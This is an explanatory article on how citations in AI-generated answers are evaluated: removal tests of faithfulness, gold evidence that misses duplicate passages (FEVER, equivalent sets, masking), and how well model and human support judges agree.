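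A moved citation shows that matching words can determine what a model cites, but it doesn't show where the model's first answer came from. That answer might have come from the Ledger article. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a model could answer from memory and cite the right article both times. So the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than 13%.

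### Can current models report what they relied on?

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on eleven leading models. The test mostly used suggestions from users instead of cited passages. A typical prompt contained a question and the remark "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to answer and end with a line naming any information it had relied on.

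The researchers then asked the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model had not adopted that answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion. Removing the whole remark leaves an ordinary question, so this test avoids the problem of broken text.

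| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |

When a suggestion changed their answer, most models rarely reported its influence. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it reported an influence almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

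These rates may not carry over to passages. When Zhou and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B passages that argued for a wrong answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake, crediting passages that had not mattered. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential passages, was 0.66 (guessing gives 0.50). Training the model on its own answers, with the final line corrected to match the removal test, raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.84.

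A model's report of where its answer came from can still reflect how it produced that answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models whether an answer they had just given came from a document or from their own knowledge. A language model stores internal values for each token it processes and uses them to process later tokens. After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the stored values for the document with those for an irrelevant one, and none of the reports changed.

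They then replaced the stored values for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run, so the models were using information stored while answering rather than rereading the document to see whether it fitted. Afendulev and colleagues used only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so their results don't show how often such reports are right.

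*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They are enough to find out whether the answer would change without a passage, since this only requires rerunning the model without it. But if the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the passage the first time, and only examining its internal workings could show that.

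### When a reader needs only support

Someone who only wants to check an answer can reasonably say that it doesn't matter what the model relied on, as long as the cited passage proves the answer. That person can still reject the citation to the Batman cartoon after reading it, because the plot summary doesn't establish who played the Joker in the film.

The reply holds if the reader opens the passage, can judge it, and needs nothing else to settle the question. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers often can't judge the passage in law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking even one statement may require understanding the text closely. These readers have to trust that the model used the passage properly. Faithfulness alone doesn't justify that trust, because a model can rely on a document and still misread it.

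A supporting passage is also not enough for someone who wants a second opinion. Suppose a doctor suggests a diagnosis, and the model gives the same diagnosis and cites a passage that supports it. The passage can't show whether the model would have reached that diagnosis without the suggestion, which is what the doctor needs to know.

Faithfulness matters most to people who use the system on documents that change. If an editor corrects the text to say that the bridge reopened three years after it closed, a model that relies on the text will answer 1977, but one that relies on memory may still answer 1976. A developer can check for this before release by changing facts in the documents and asking the same questions again.

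## What if the text supports the answer in a place nobody annotated?

A system that answers 1976 and cites "It reopened in 1976." gives the reader enough to check the answer. But the annotators marked a different sentence, so the citation scores 0 by position and only 0.29 by shared words. To credit such citations, someone has to add the sentences to the gold evidence or review the citations that don't match it.

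### Several complete sets of evidence

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) let annotators list several sets of evidence for a claim in *FEVER*, their dataset of 185,445 claims. A system decides whether Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information, and cites sentences for the first two verdicts. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Its evidence is two sentences from different articles, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other describing that county as the most populous. A system that cites only one of them gets no credit.

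The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the system gives the right label and cites at least one complete set of annotated evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" need no evidence. If the claim were "The bridge reopened in 1976", annotators could list the sentence about the repairs as one set and "It reopened in 1976" as another, and a system could cite either.

Extra sentences don't lower this score, so the rules allow at most five sentences per claim to prevent systems from citing whole articles, as *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) explains. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset whose evidence includes table cells as well as sentences, also leaves precision out of its score because the annotated evidence is unlikely to be exhaustive. It limits the number of cited items instead.

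Even with a limit of five sentences, systems had little reason to be selective. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a contest among 23 teams. The second-place team had an evidence precision of only 22.2%, while the fourth-place team had 92.2% and the highest evidence F1. These systems are long outdated, but the results show that, under this rule, a reader may have to look through five sentences to find the useful one.

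The list of acceptable sets also has to be complete, and FEVER's isn't. For 1% of the claims, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators, who were supposed to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, had found 72.36% of those sentences. Many of the missing sentences were evidence for claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor," for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of films.

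A supporting sentence that the annotators missed matters only if a system cites it, but this happened fairly often. Thorne and colleagues read 961 outputs of their own system that had the wrong label or the wrong evidence according to the scorer. In 210 of them (21.85%), the system had found valid evidence that was not annotated. Some of these outputs may also have had the wrong label and so not deserved credit.

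### Listing passages fact by fact

Listing every complete set of passages becomes unwieldy when an answer needs several facts and each fact appears in several places. If an answer needs two facts and each appears in three passages, there are nine possible sets. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) list the passages separately for each fact, which takes only six entries in this example.

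A fact unit is a fact needed to derive the answer. A question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. Each fact unit has an equivalent evidence set, which contains every gold passage that establishes the fact on its own and every strict copy of the fact. A strict copy is a passage that gives the same value for the same thing. For example, "fully 92%" is a strict copy of "92%", but "about a third" is only a loose copy of "33%", so it is excluded. Cited evidence is complete if it includes at least one passage from every fact unit's set.

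One of their example questions asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7 of a report, but the same figure, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. All four belong to the same equivalent set.

The bridge example shows a weakness of this approach. If an annotator treats the year of reopening as one fact, both passages about the reopening establish it. But the annotator could split the answer into two facts, that the bridge closed in 1974 and that the repairs took two years. The sentence "It reopened in 1976" states neither, so it would be outside both sets. In FEVER's format, the sentence could be another complete set. Annotators who work fact by fact therefore need to check whether the text also gives the result of a calculation directly.

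### How common are copies?

Yuan and colleagues checked 420 questions from two benchmarks on long documents with text, tables and charts. In MMLongBench-Doc, a system answers questions about a whole PDF. In MMDocRAG, it receives 15 candidate quotes, which can be passages or images, and has to cite the right ones.

In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of the questions had a candidate outside the gold evidence that supplied a required fact by itself. An earlier sample of 60 MMLongBench-Doc questions gave a much higher rate, 42.6%, but the researchers were still settling their rules at the time, so they rely on the later sample.

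Claude, a language model, did all the annotation. Two people then independently checked 30 questions from each benchmark, half of which Claude had labelled as having a copy. They confirmed all 15 of these labels for MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 for MMDocRAG. In each benchmark, both people also found copies for 2 of the 15 questions where Claude had found none.

The true rates are therefore probably higher. If r is the measured rate, c the share of positive labels that people confirmed and m the share of negative labels that were wrong, then:

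corrected rate = r × c + (1 − r) × m

For MMLongBench-Doc this is 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 0.133, or about 30%. But m is estimated from only 15 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a range of about 23% to 50%.

The rate also depends heavily on the type of document. Copies affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports but only 1 of 24 about tutorials. This makes sense because a company reports its net income in several statements and again in a summary, while a slide deck usually makes each point once.

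Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, found a similar contrast in collections of text. They had a model split documents into single facts and pick up to three useful ones from each passage of about 512 tokens. For each of these, software found similar facts in other passages, and a model decided whether they were equivalent. The gold evidence for a question then included every passage with an equivalent fact. The table gives the share of the selected facts that also appeared in another passage, and the cost of finding the repeats:

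| Collection | Facts that appear elsewhere | Cost of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reports of six technology companies | 63.2% | $30.93 |
| Patents | 49.7% | $32.14 |
| US federal law | 25.1% | $30.97 |
| Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA | 1.4% | $2.69 |

The figure for Wikipedia is low, so the problem is probably easy to overlook on benchmarks like HotpotQA. The laws repeat fewer facts than the financial reports but take as much work to check, probably because they contain many similar sentences that state different things.

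### Search results that count as misses

Copies also affect how search tools score. Yuan and colleagues had four tools rank the pages of each document and measured how often the top-ranked page contained the required evidence. For 46 questions with a copy on another page, they scored the rankings once against the gold pages and once against the equivalent sets. With the equivalent sets, the score for BM25, a standard method based on matching words, rose from 19.6% to 43.5%. The score for ColQwen2, which compares the question with images of the pages, rose from 43.5% to 56.5%. The other two tools' scores rose by 17 and 20 percentage points.

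Across all 208 questions tested, the increase was only 3 to 5 points. Correcting errors in the benchmark's page labels, such as a printed page number used as the position in the PDF file, made a bigger difference of 5 to 10 points. When repairing a benchmark, it is probably better to check the existing labels before looking for copies.

### Three ways to give credit for a copy

For citations, Yuan and colleagues compared MMDocRAG's original F1 with three new rules, called A, C and R. All three count a cited copy as correct when calculating precision. They differ in recall:

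- Under rule A, recall is still the share of gold quotes that the system cited.
- Under rule C, a gold quote also counts as found if the cited quotes cover every fact it supplies.
- Under rule R, recall is the share of required facts that the cited quotes cover.

Some gold quotes, such as a table's caption, supply no required fact. The paper's term for them is contextual gold. Systems still have to cite them under rule C, but not under rule R.

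Suppose the gold evidence for the bridge consists of the sentence about the repairs and a heading, "History of the bridge". A system cites only "It reopened in 1976.", and the annotator has treated the year of reopening as one fact:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Rule A, the citation now counts as correct, but the sentence about the repairs still counts as missing, so recall and F1 stay at 0.

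The same pattern appeared when Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 questions. The average F1 rose from 0.533 to only 0.552 under rule A, but to 0.601 under rule C and 0.627 under rule R. Of the citations originally scored as wrong, 11.4% were strict copies. Of the gold quotes originally scored as missed, 29.3% were covered by a copy that the system had cited, and another 31.0% were contextual gold.

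Recall also changes because the gold quotes repeated each other in 45.9% of the questions. If both passages about the reopening are in the gold evidence, a system that cites one of them has an original recall of 0.5. Under rule C its recall is 1, because the second passage adds no new information.

The original score therefore favoured systems that cite a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th under rule C and GPT-4.1 mini from 10th to 21st. Both cite about five quotes per question. A version of Qwen2.5-14B that the benchmark's creators had trained for the task cites about two, and it rose from 20th to 4th. GPT-4.1 stayed first. (Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranks matter only as a test of the scoring rules.)

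Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, rule C reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. About two in five of the reversed pairs had been less than 0.01 apart, so their original order meant little. But the share of reversed pairs rose to 18.4% among the 34 strongest systems, those with an original F1 above 0.6.

Claude's labels add some uncertainty. Two people reviewed the labels for 30 of the 200 MMDocRAG questions, and both accepted only 74% of the cases in which Claude had decided that a quote establishes a fact by itself. Using the reviewers' labels for those 30 questions lowered the share of reversed pairs slightly, to 10.2%. This is only a partial check, because the other 170 questions kept Claude's labels.

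It is debatable whether rule C or R is better. A caption can identify the company a table is about, which is a reason to require it. But a slide title may add nothing, and under rule C a system still loses recall for leaving it out. Yuan and colleagues use C to correct for copies and treat R as an upper limit, because R also changes what the system has to cite.

They also tested whether cheaper methods could decide which quotes establish which facts. Matching the numbers and quoted phrases in a fact found 68% of the relations that both reviewers accepted, but only 21% of its matches were right. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better:

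| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers and phrases | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Claude's annotation | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Neither small model matched Claude closely enough on both measures to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Claude is also a language model, so this is evidence against using these two models, not models in general.

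### Masking one passage leaves the others

Copies of the answer also complicate removal tests. After a program masks the sentence about the repairs, a system can still find 1976 in the later paragraph. The test correctly shows that the system can answer without the masked sentence, but it doesn't show that the system answered without using the text.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave four models six pages from a document, including both the gold evidence and at least one copy. They first covered the gold evidence with gray boxes, and then covered every passage known to establish the fact. (One model received text, with a marker in place of the masked lines.) The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing masked:

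| Model | Questions | Still right with gold evidence masked | Still right with all known passages masked | Right in the first test, wrong in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

Masking only the gold evidence would therefore have failed to show that 41% to 56% of the correct answers depended on the document. Random masks of the same size changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so damage to the pages doesn't explain the result.

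The percentages don't apply to questions in general, because every question in the table has a copy and the researchers made sure the copy was among the six pages. Some masks also failed to hide the fact. The researchers ran the same test on facts that seemed to appear only once, leaving out questions a model could answer without the document. They had decided beforehand that no more than 20% of those answers should survive masking, but 20.4% did for InternVL3-8B and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, often because the value was still visible in a picture or repeated elsewhere. These leaks let answers survive both masks, so they would make the effect in the last column look smaller.

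Masking every copy still can't show which passage a model used. If two passages give the year, the model could still answer correctly after losing either one, whichever it had used. A related method, ContextCite, removes random combinations of passages and estimates how much each one contributed to the answer. When a copy was present, the gold passage got only about a third of the score it got when the fact appeared once, because ContextCite split the score among the copies.

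Benchmarks that use masking to choose their gold evidence can end up with too few questions whose evidence has a copy elsewhere. DocAttriBench masks each element of a page, chooses the one whose removal makes a model least sure of the answer, and filters out ambiguous cases. Of the MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues could compare, DocAttriBench kept 78 of the 115 without a copy but only 11 of the 30 with one. They didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure the filtering caused the difference.

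Yuan and colleagues tried to find and mask copies automatically. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write down the fact in the gold passage, search for similar passages and check each one. It found only 47% of the pages with known copies, but masking what it found still lowered the share of surviving answers to between 32% and 38% for the three models in the full comparison. That drop was nearly four fifths as large as the drop from masking all the annotated passages. The mask worked better than the 47% suggests because it only had to cover copies on the six pages that the answering model saw.

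A simpler program masked every block of text that contained the same number or phrase. It removed the answer at least as reliably, but it covered three times as much of the pages. A figure such as "41%" can appear many times in a report with different meanings, and most of the extra blocks were not copies.

### When the list of acceptable passages is too short

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) describes a benchmark with 6,211 questions about 494 scientific papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and listed alternative quotes for each section needed to answer them. A system has to cite at least one of these quotes from every required section. If it cites one from only two of three sections, it scores 0.667 for the question.

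An earlier version put all the quotes in one list and measured recall. Suppose a question needs evidence about the methods and the results, with three acceptable quotes for each. A system that cites all three quotes about the methods and none about the results has a recall of 3/6. A system that cites one quote about each has a recall of 2/6, even though only its evidence is complete. Under the new rule, the first system scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

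The largest change was on questions with a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none. A system should refuse to answer these or point out the mistake. At first, only quotes from a prepared list counted, and the list often contained one quote or none. Imran and Solanky then changed the rule to accept any quote from the paper. Scores rose by about 65 points, although the systems' behaviour had not changed.

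The new rule checks only that a quote is real, so those 65 points don't measure how much good evidence was missing from the lists. A system that corrects a false premise about the bridge and cites "A toll was charged until 1988" would pass, whatever the premise was. The old rule was clearly too strict, but the new one is too lenient to show how often the cited passages support the correction.

The test was also small. Under the new rule, the eight models scored between 0.478 and 0.870, and every score is a multiple of 1/23, which suggests there were only 23 questions of this kind. Nobody has systematically checked the questions or the listed quotes against human judgement.

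### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to hire more annotators and accept any passage that one of them marked. This works well if only a few passages support the answer. Suppose two passages support it equally well and each annotator picks one at random. With two annotators, one of the passages stays unmarked half the time, and with four this falls to one time in eight. But if five passages support the answer equally well, a system that cites one at random still has a 41% chance of choosing one that none of the four annotators marked.

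Real annotators don't choose at random, which can make the omissions worse. If they all follow QASPER's rule of preferring earlier paragraphs, they will leave out the same copies of the evidence, no matter how many annotators the benchmark uses.

Equivalent sets avoid this because someone deliberately searches for the copies. Models can do this search cheaply. Cho and Lee spent $96.73 on finding repeated facts for a benchmark with 2,418 questions, or about four cents per question, whereas DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals an average of $13 per article for exhaustive marking. But the models' decisions also need checking. When eight researchers reviewed how a model filtered facts and questions for Cho and Lee, the model agreed with them only 70% to 75% of the time. Deciding whether two facts are equivalent is a different task, so models could be more or less accurate at it.

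Benchmark builders can also wait until systems cite unlisted passages and judge only those. Thorne and colleagues recommended this for FEVER, and volunteers did it after the 2018 contest. By the time of the contest report, they had made 1,003 annotations on 618 claims and found 308 new sets of evidence. They also found that Wikipedia supported or refuted 87 claims labeled "not enough information". A system that had found this evidence would have lost credit for its label as well as its citation. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how much evidence is missing from the whole dataset.

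Judging only the passages that systems cite saves a lot of work, but it favours the systems whose citations were judged. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, measured this effect in a collection of 500,000 scientific abstracts, too many to annotate in full. They took the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems, which gave 732 distinct pairs of a claim and an abstract. Annotators found evidence in 251 of these pairs, more than doubling the 209 already known.

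Wadden and colleagues then rescored each system without the evidence that only its own predictions had brought in. For three of the four, F1 fell by about 15%. One of them dropped from 50.3 to 42.3. A fifth system, which arrived too late for its predictions to be judged, scored 41.4. It looked about nine points worse than that system, but most of the gap came from the judging. (All five systems are outdated.)

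Evaluators should therefore either compare a new system with these lower scores or judge its unlisted citations. The second option is fairer, but the judging has to continue for as long as people use the benchmark, and every new piece of evidence can change the scores of older systems.

For long documents that repeat themselves, such as financial reports, it makes sense to build equivalent sets first and then judge a sample of each new system's unlisted citations. The sets catch most of the obvious copies with little work, and the sample shows how many are still missing. On short passages, annotators can mark everything that supports the answer, which in the bridge text would mean one more sentence.

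## Can a judge of support replace comparison with annotated evidence?

A benchmark can avoid the search for copies by using a support judge instead of gold evidence. The judge, a person or a model, reads each statement with its cited passage and decides whether the passage supports the statement. For "The bridge reopened in 1976", the judge could accept either the sentence about the repairs or the one in the later paragraph, regardless of which one annotators would have marked.

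Support judges can also test answers to questions that nobody has annotated. A chatbot might answer a new question with twenty statements, each with its own citation, and there is no gold evidence to compare the citations with.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues described Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a procedure for human judges. The judge decides whether a statement can be inferred from all its cited passages taken together (Xu, Qi and colleagues, *CiteEval*, 2025). Human judging is slow, so later work used an entailment model, which is trained to classify whether one text follows from another. ALCE, a benchmark Gao and colleagues published in 2023, scores citations this way. Many newer evaluations prompt a general language model instead.

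The usual scores are:

citation recall = statements that their cited passages support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose a system writes three statements about the bridge:

| Statement | Cited sentences | Supported? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | The opening | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "It reopened in 1976." | The repairs and the toll | Yes | 1 of 2 |
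| "The toll paid for the repairs." | The toll | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/4, or 0.50. If the system dropped the citation from its third statement, recall would stay the same but precision would rise to 0.67. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving doubtful statements uncited, so precision should be reported with recall.

Citation recall, unlike recall against gold evidence, measures how many statements have support, so a system that cites one of five equally good passages gets full marks.

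A yes/no judge has trouble with evidence that is split between passages. In the FitBand example, the line about the launch and the line about the company's location support "A Mumbai company launched FitBand" only together, so checking each citation by itself would give a precision of 0.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale that gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The track tested systems that search a collection of web passages and answer from what they find. To save money, the judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20. A sentence that needs two passages could therefore rarely get more than half a point.

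Neither score measures how much supported information the reader gets. One system in the track averaged 4.8 sentences per answer and scored 0.793 on both precision and recall. Another averaged 14.2 sentences and scored 0.654 on precision and 0.401 on recall, because it left many sentences uncited. Multiplying recall by average length gives roughly 3.8 supported sentences per answer for the first system and 5.7 for the second.

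### What a judge cannot see

A judge who sees only a statement and its citation can't tell whether the system ignored a better passage. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a system explains inertia and cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full recall, but a physics book would have been a more credible source. Entailment scores can also be too low, because a partly supporting passage gets the lowest precision even if the search found nothing better. Such a passage still helps a reader more than no citation.

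Some statements don't need a supporting passage. In the answers that Xu and colleagues had people annotate, 13% of the statements repeated the question, followed from earlier statements or came from the model's own knowledge. One was a calculation of the calories in an Oreo without its filling. A score that requires a citation for every statement also penalises these.

Xu and colleagues had people read all the retrieved passages, suggest better citations, and rate the existing ones from 1 to 5. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774. The table shows how closely several automatic measures correlated with these ratings:

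| Measure | Model | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic AIS, recall | T5-XXL | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| AttriScore, strict version | GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| LQAC, recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval's own measure | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

The comparison favours CiteEval because the raters' guidelines covered redundant citations and missing evidence as well as support, so a measure of support alone was bound to miss part of what they rated. The results are good evidence that citation quality involves more than support, but they don't show how often the entailment models were wrong about support. The three rows for GPT-4o show that the choice of measure matters a lot even when the model is the same.

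A judge can notice an ignored passage if it also reads the passages that the system didn't cite. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, have a model check every statement in an answer against every source the system lists. They then calculate:

citation accuracy = supporting citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = supporting citations / all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it

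If a system lists both paragraphs about the bridge as sources but cites only the first for the reopening, its accuracy for that statement is 1 and its thoroughness is 0.5. Like recall against exhaustive evidence, thoroughness penalizes the system for omitting the second paragraph, even though a reader who needs only one good passage loses nothing. It also covers only the sources the system listed, whereas an annotator can search the whole text.

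Support scores don't measure whether the system answered the question. "The bridge opened in 1932" gets a full score if the cited passage supports it, even if the question was when the bridge reopened.

### How well judges agree with people

In one of the largest comparisons, from the TREC track, GPT-4o and assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separately judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage. They chose the same grade for 56% of the pairs. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement was 72%.

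Cohen's kappa, estimated from the published totals for each grade, is about 0.33 when assessors worked without help and 0.57 when they saw GPT-4o's grade. Some assessors may have deferred to that grade, and the topics also differed, so the increase doesn't show that seeing the grade improved their judgment.

GPT-4o was more lenient. Without help, people found no support in 35% of the pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

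Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among those first judged without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51%, with the assessor on 31%, and with neither on 18%. This is some evidence that GPT-4o was right more often than the assessors when they differed, but it depends on one person's judgement. The kappas for these pairs, 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors, are low partly because all of them were disputed.

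Judges agreed much better on how the systems ranked. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, was above 0.79. Without ties, this means about nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with the open model GPT-OSS 120B as judge. Its ranking of systems was close to the assessors', but scores on individual questions varied more.

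A model judge's errors on individual citations can cancel out over a whole test, and a judge that is equally lenient with every system won't change their ranking. A model judge is therefore more useful for choosing between systems than for checking whether a particular citation supports its answer.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which annotator's labels it is scored against. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with another on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators labelled different sets of claims, which may explain part of the gap, but they agreed on only 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule against overstatement.

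*GANDR* (2026) tests a judge on legal answers. Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims and agreed on 131 of them (kappa 0.846). On those 131, the judge flagged 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of the claims it flagged needed it.

The judge would probably catch less than 87.5% of the bad claims in ordinary use. The sample contained equal numbers of claims from each of the judge's four verdicts, so the judge had flagged about three quarters of them. The published figures imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims, and that people questioned 11 of those 35. If the judge passed 80% of the claims in ordinary answers, and its passes and flags were each wrong as often as in the sample, it would catch only about 39% of the bad claims.

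Comparing judges only with other models can hide errors that the models share. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judges and finds no statistically clear difference in how well they judge factual support. But a council of six models produced the reference labels, so a cheap judge that passes this test agrees with other models but might not agree with people. On the disputed TREC pairs judged without help, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o but −0.20 with the assessors.

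### The same citations, 3% or 18% unsupported

A system's measured citation support can vary greatly with the strictness of the judge. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges check the same answers about scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across judges.

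They also tested the judges on 208 scientific claims with human labels. Three of the results were:

| Judge | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

These error rates determine what a judge will report. If U is the true share of unsupported citations, then:

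reported share = U × share of bad citations rejected + (1 − U) × share of good citations rejected

If 10% of the citations are bad, AttrScore-3B would flag 14% of all citations (0.10 × 0.54 + 0.90 × 0.10), and more than half of those it flagged would be good. DeBERTa would flag 77%.

None of the judges' figures for the real answers were close to 77%, so those citations must have been much easier to judge than the test claims. A judge's error rates on one kind of text therefore can't be used to correct its results on another.

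Judges also flag different citations. For three of the judges, agreement on what to flag, measured as the F1 between two sets of flagged citations, was only 0.27 to 0.30. On average, fewer than a third of one judge's flags match another's, so a reader who checked only the flagged citations would check largely different ones depending on the judge.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Venkit and colleagues tested public search and research tools in August 2025 with 303 questions. Newer versions have replaced these tools, but the results show how far apart accuracy and thoroughness can be:

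| Research tool | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% |

Copilot and Perplexity left out most of the supporting citations they could have given. The judge was a language model, GPT-5 by default, which made about 80,000 decisions. On 100 checks, its verdicts correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62). GPT-5's own research tool ranked first, and the test can't rule out that the judge favoured its style.

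*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) uses unanswered research questions to test three models that can search biomedical databases. Only 0.7% of the models' 4,863 citations were to papers or trials that did not exist. But when GLM-5.1 judged 4,649 of the real citations, it rated only 37.4% as fully supportive, 46.7% as partially supportive and 15.9% as unsupportive. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine.

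Opus 4.7 judged the same citations and found fewer without support:

| System | Real citations | No support, GLM-5.1 as judge | No support, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, and GLM-5.1 did not favor its own citations. DeepSeek-V4 supplied most of the citations, so its results largely determine the figures in the bottom row. If each system counts equally, the judges' averages are 30.0% and 28.5%, much closer than those figures.

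The judges agreed with each other more than with people. Their kappa was 0.755 on a sample of 118 citations, while a small check by non-experts gave kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51, and the non-experts rejected fewer citations than the judges did. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge until experts have checked it.

A model had also written reference answers for the benchmark. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but about 74% of the citations did not support the claim. Using these citations as gold evidence would have rewarded systems for repeating bad citations.

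### Overlap, similarity and support on the same citations

In a study of citations with verbatim snippets, Yeginbergen and colleagues compared overlap with the gold evidence, similarity of meaning, a model judge and human judges. To measure similarity, they used a small model to turn each claim and snippet into a list of numbers, then calculated how close the lists were.

Three of the methods chose or corrected their evidence after the model had written its answer. On ambiguous factual questions, their order on overlap was exactly the reverse of their order on similarity:

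| Method | Snippet F1 against gold evidence | Similarity of claim and snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then search for evidence | 75.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with misquotations corrected | 61.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B with misquotations corrected | 41.8 | 73.5 |

Similarity is a poor measure of support. "The bridge reopened in 1974" is very similar to "The bridge reopened in 1976" but does not support it. Models that write a claim and its snippet together also tend to use similar words for both, as Yeginbergen and colleagues point out.

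GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 5 how well each snippet supported its claim. The average ratings were high for every method, and highest when a program had corrected the misquotations. Even with this correction, Gemma-3-12B's snippet F1 on expert-written questions was only 30.1.

One explanation is that many of the snippets were good evidence that nobody had marked. Another is that the models made well-supported statements that the question didn't call for. A claim that repeats a passage will get a high support rating even if the passage is irrelevant to the question. The judge also rated relevance, and those ratings were slightly lower on average, which is consistent with both explanations.

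Two of the researchers rated 50 of the corrected Gemma-3-12B citations on the same scale. Most of their disagreements, both with each other and with GPT-5.4, were between neighbouring ratings such as 1 and 2. The researchers therefore grouped 1 and 2 as no support, treated 3 as partial support, and grouped 4 and 5 as full support. Grouping 4 with 5 also fixed a flaw in the scale, which gave a 4 to snippets with points that the claim didn't mention, even though such snippets can fully support the claim.

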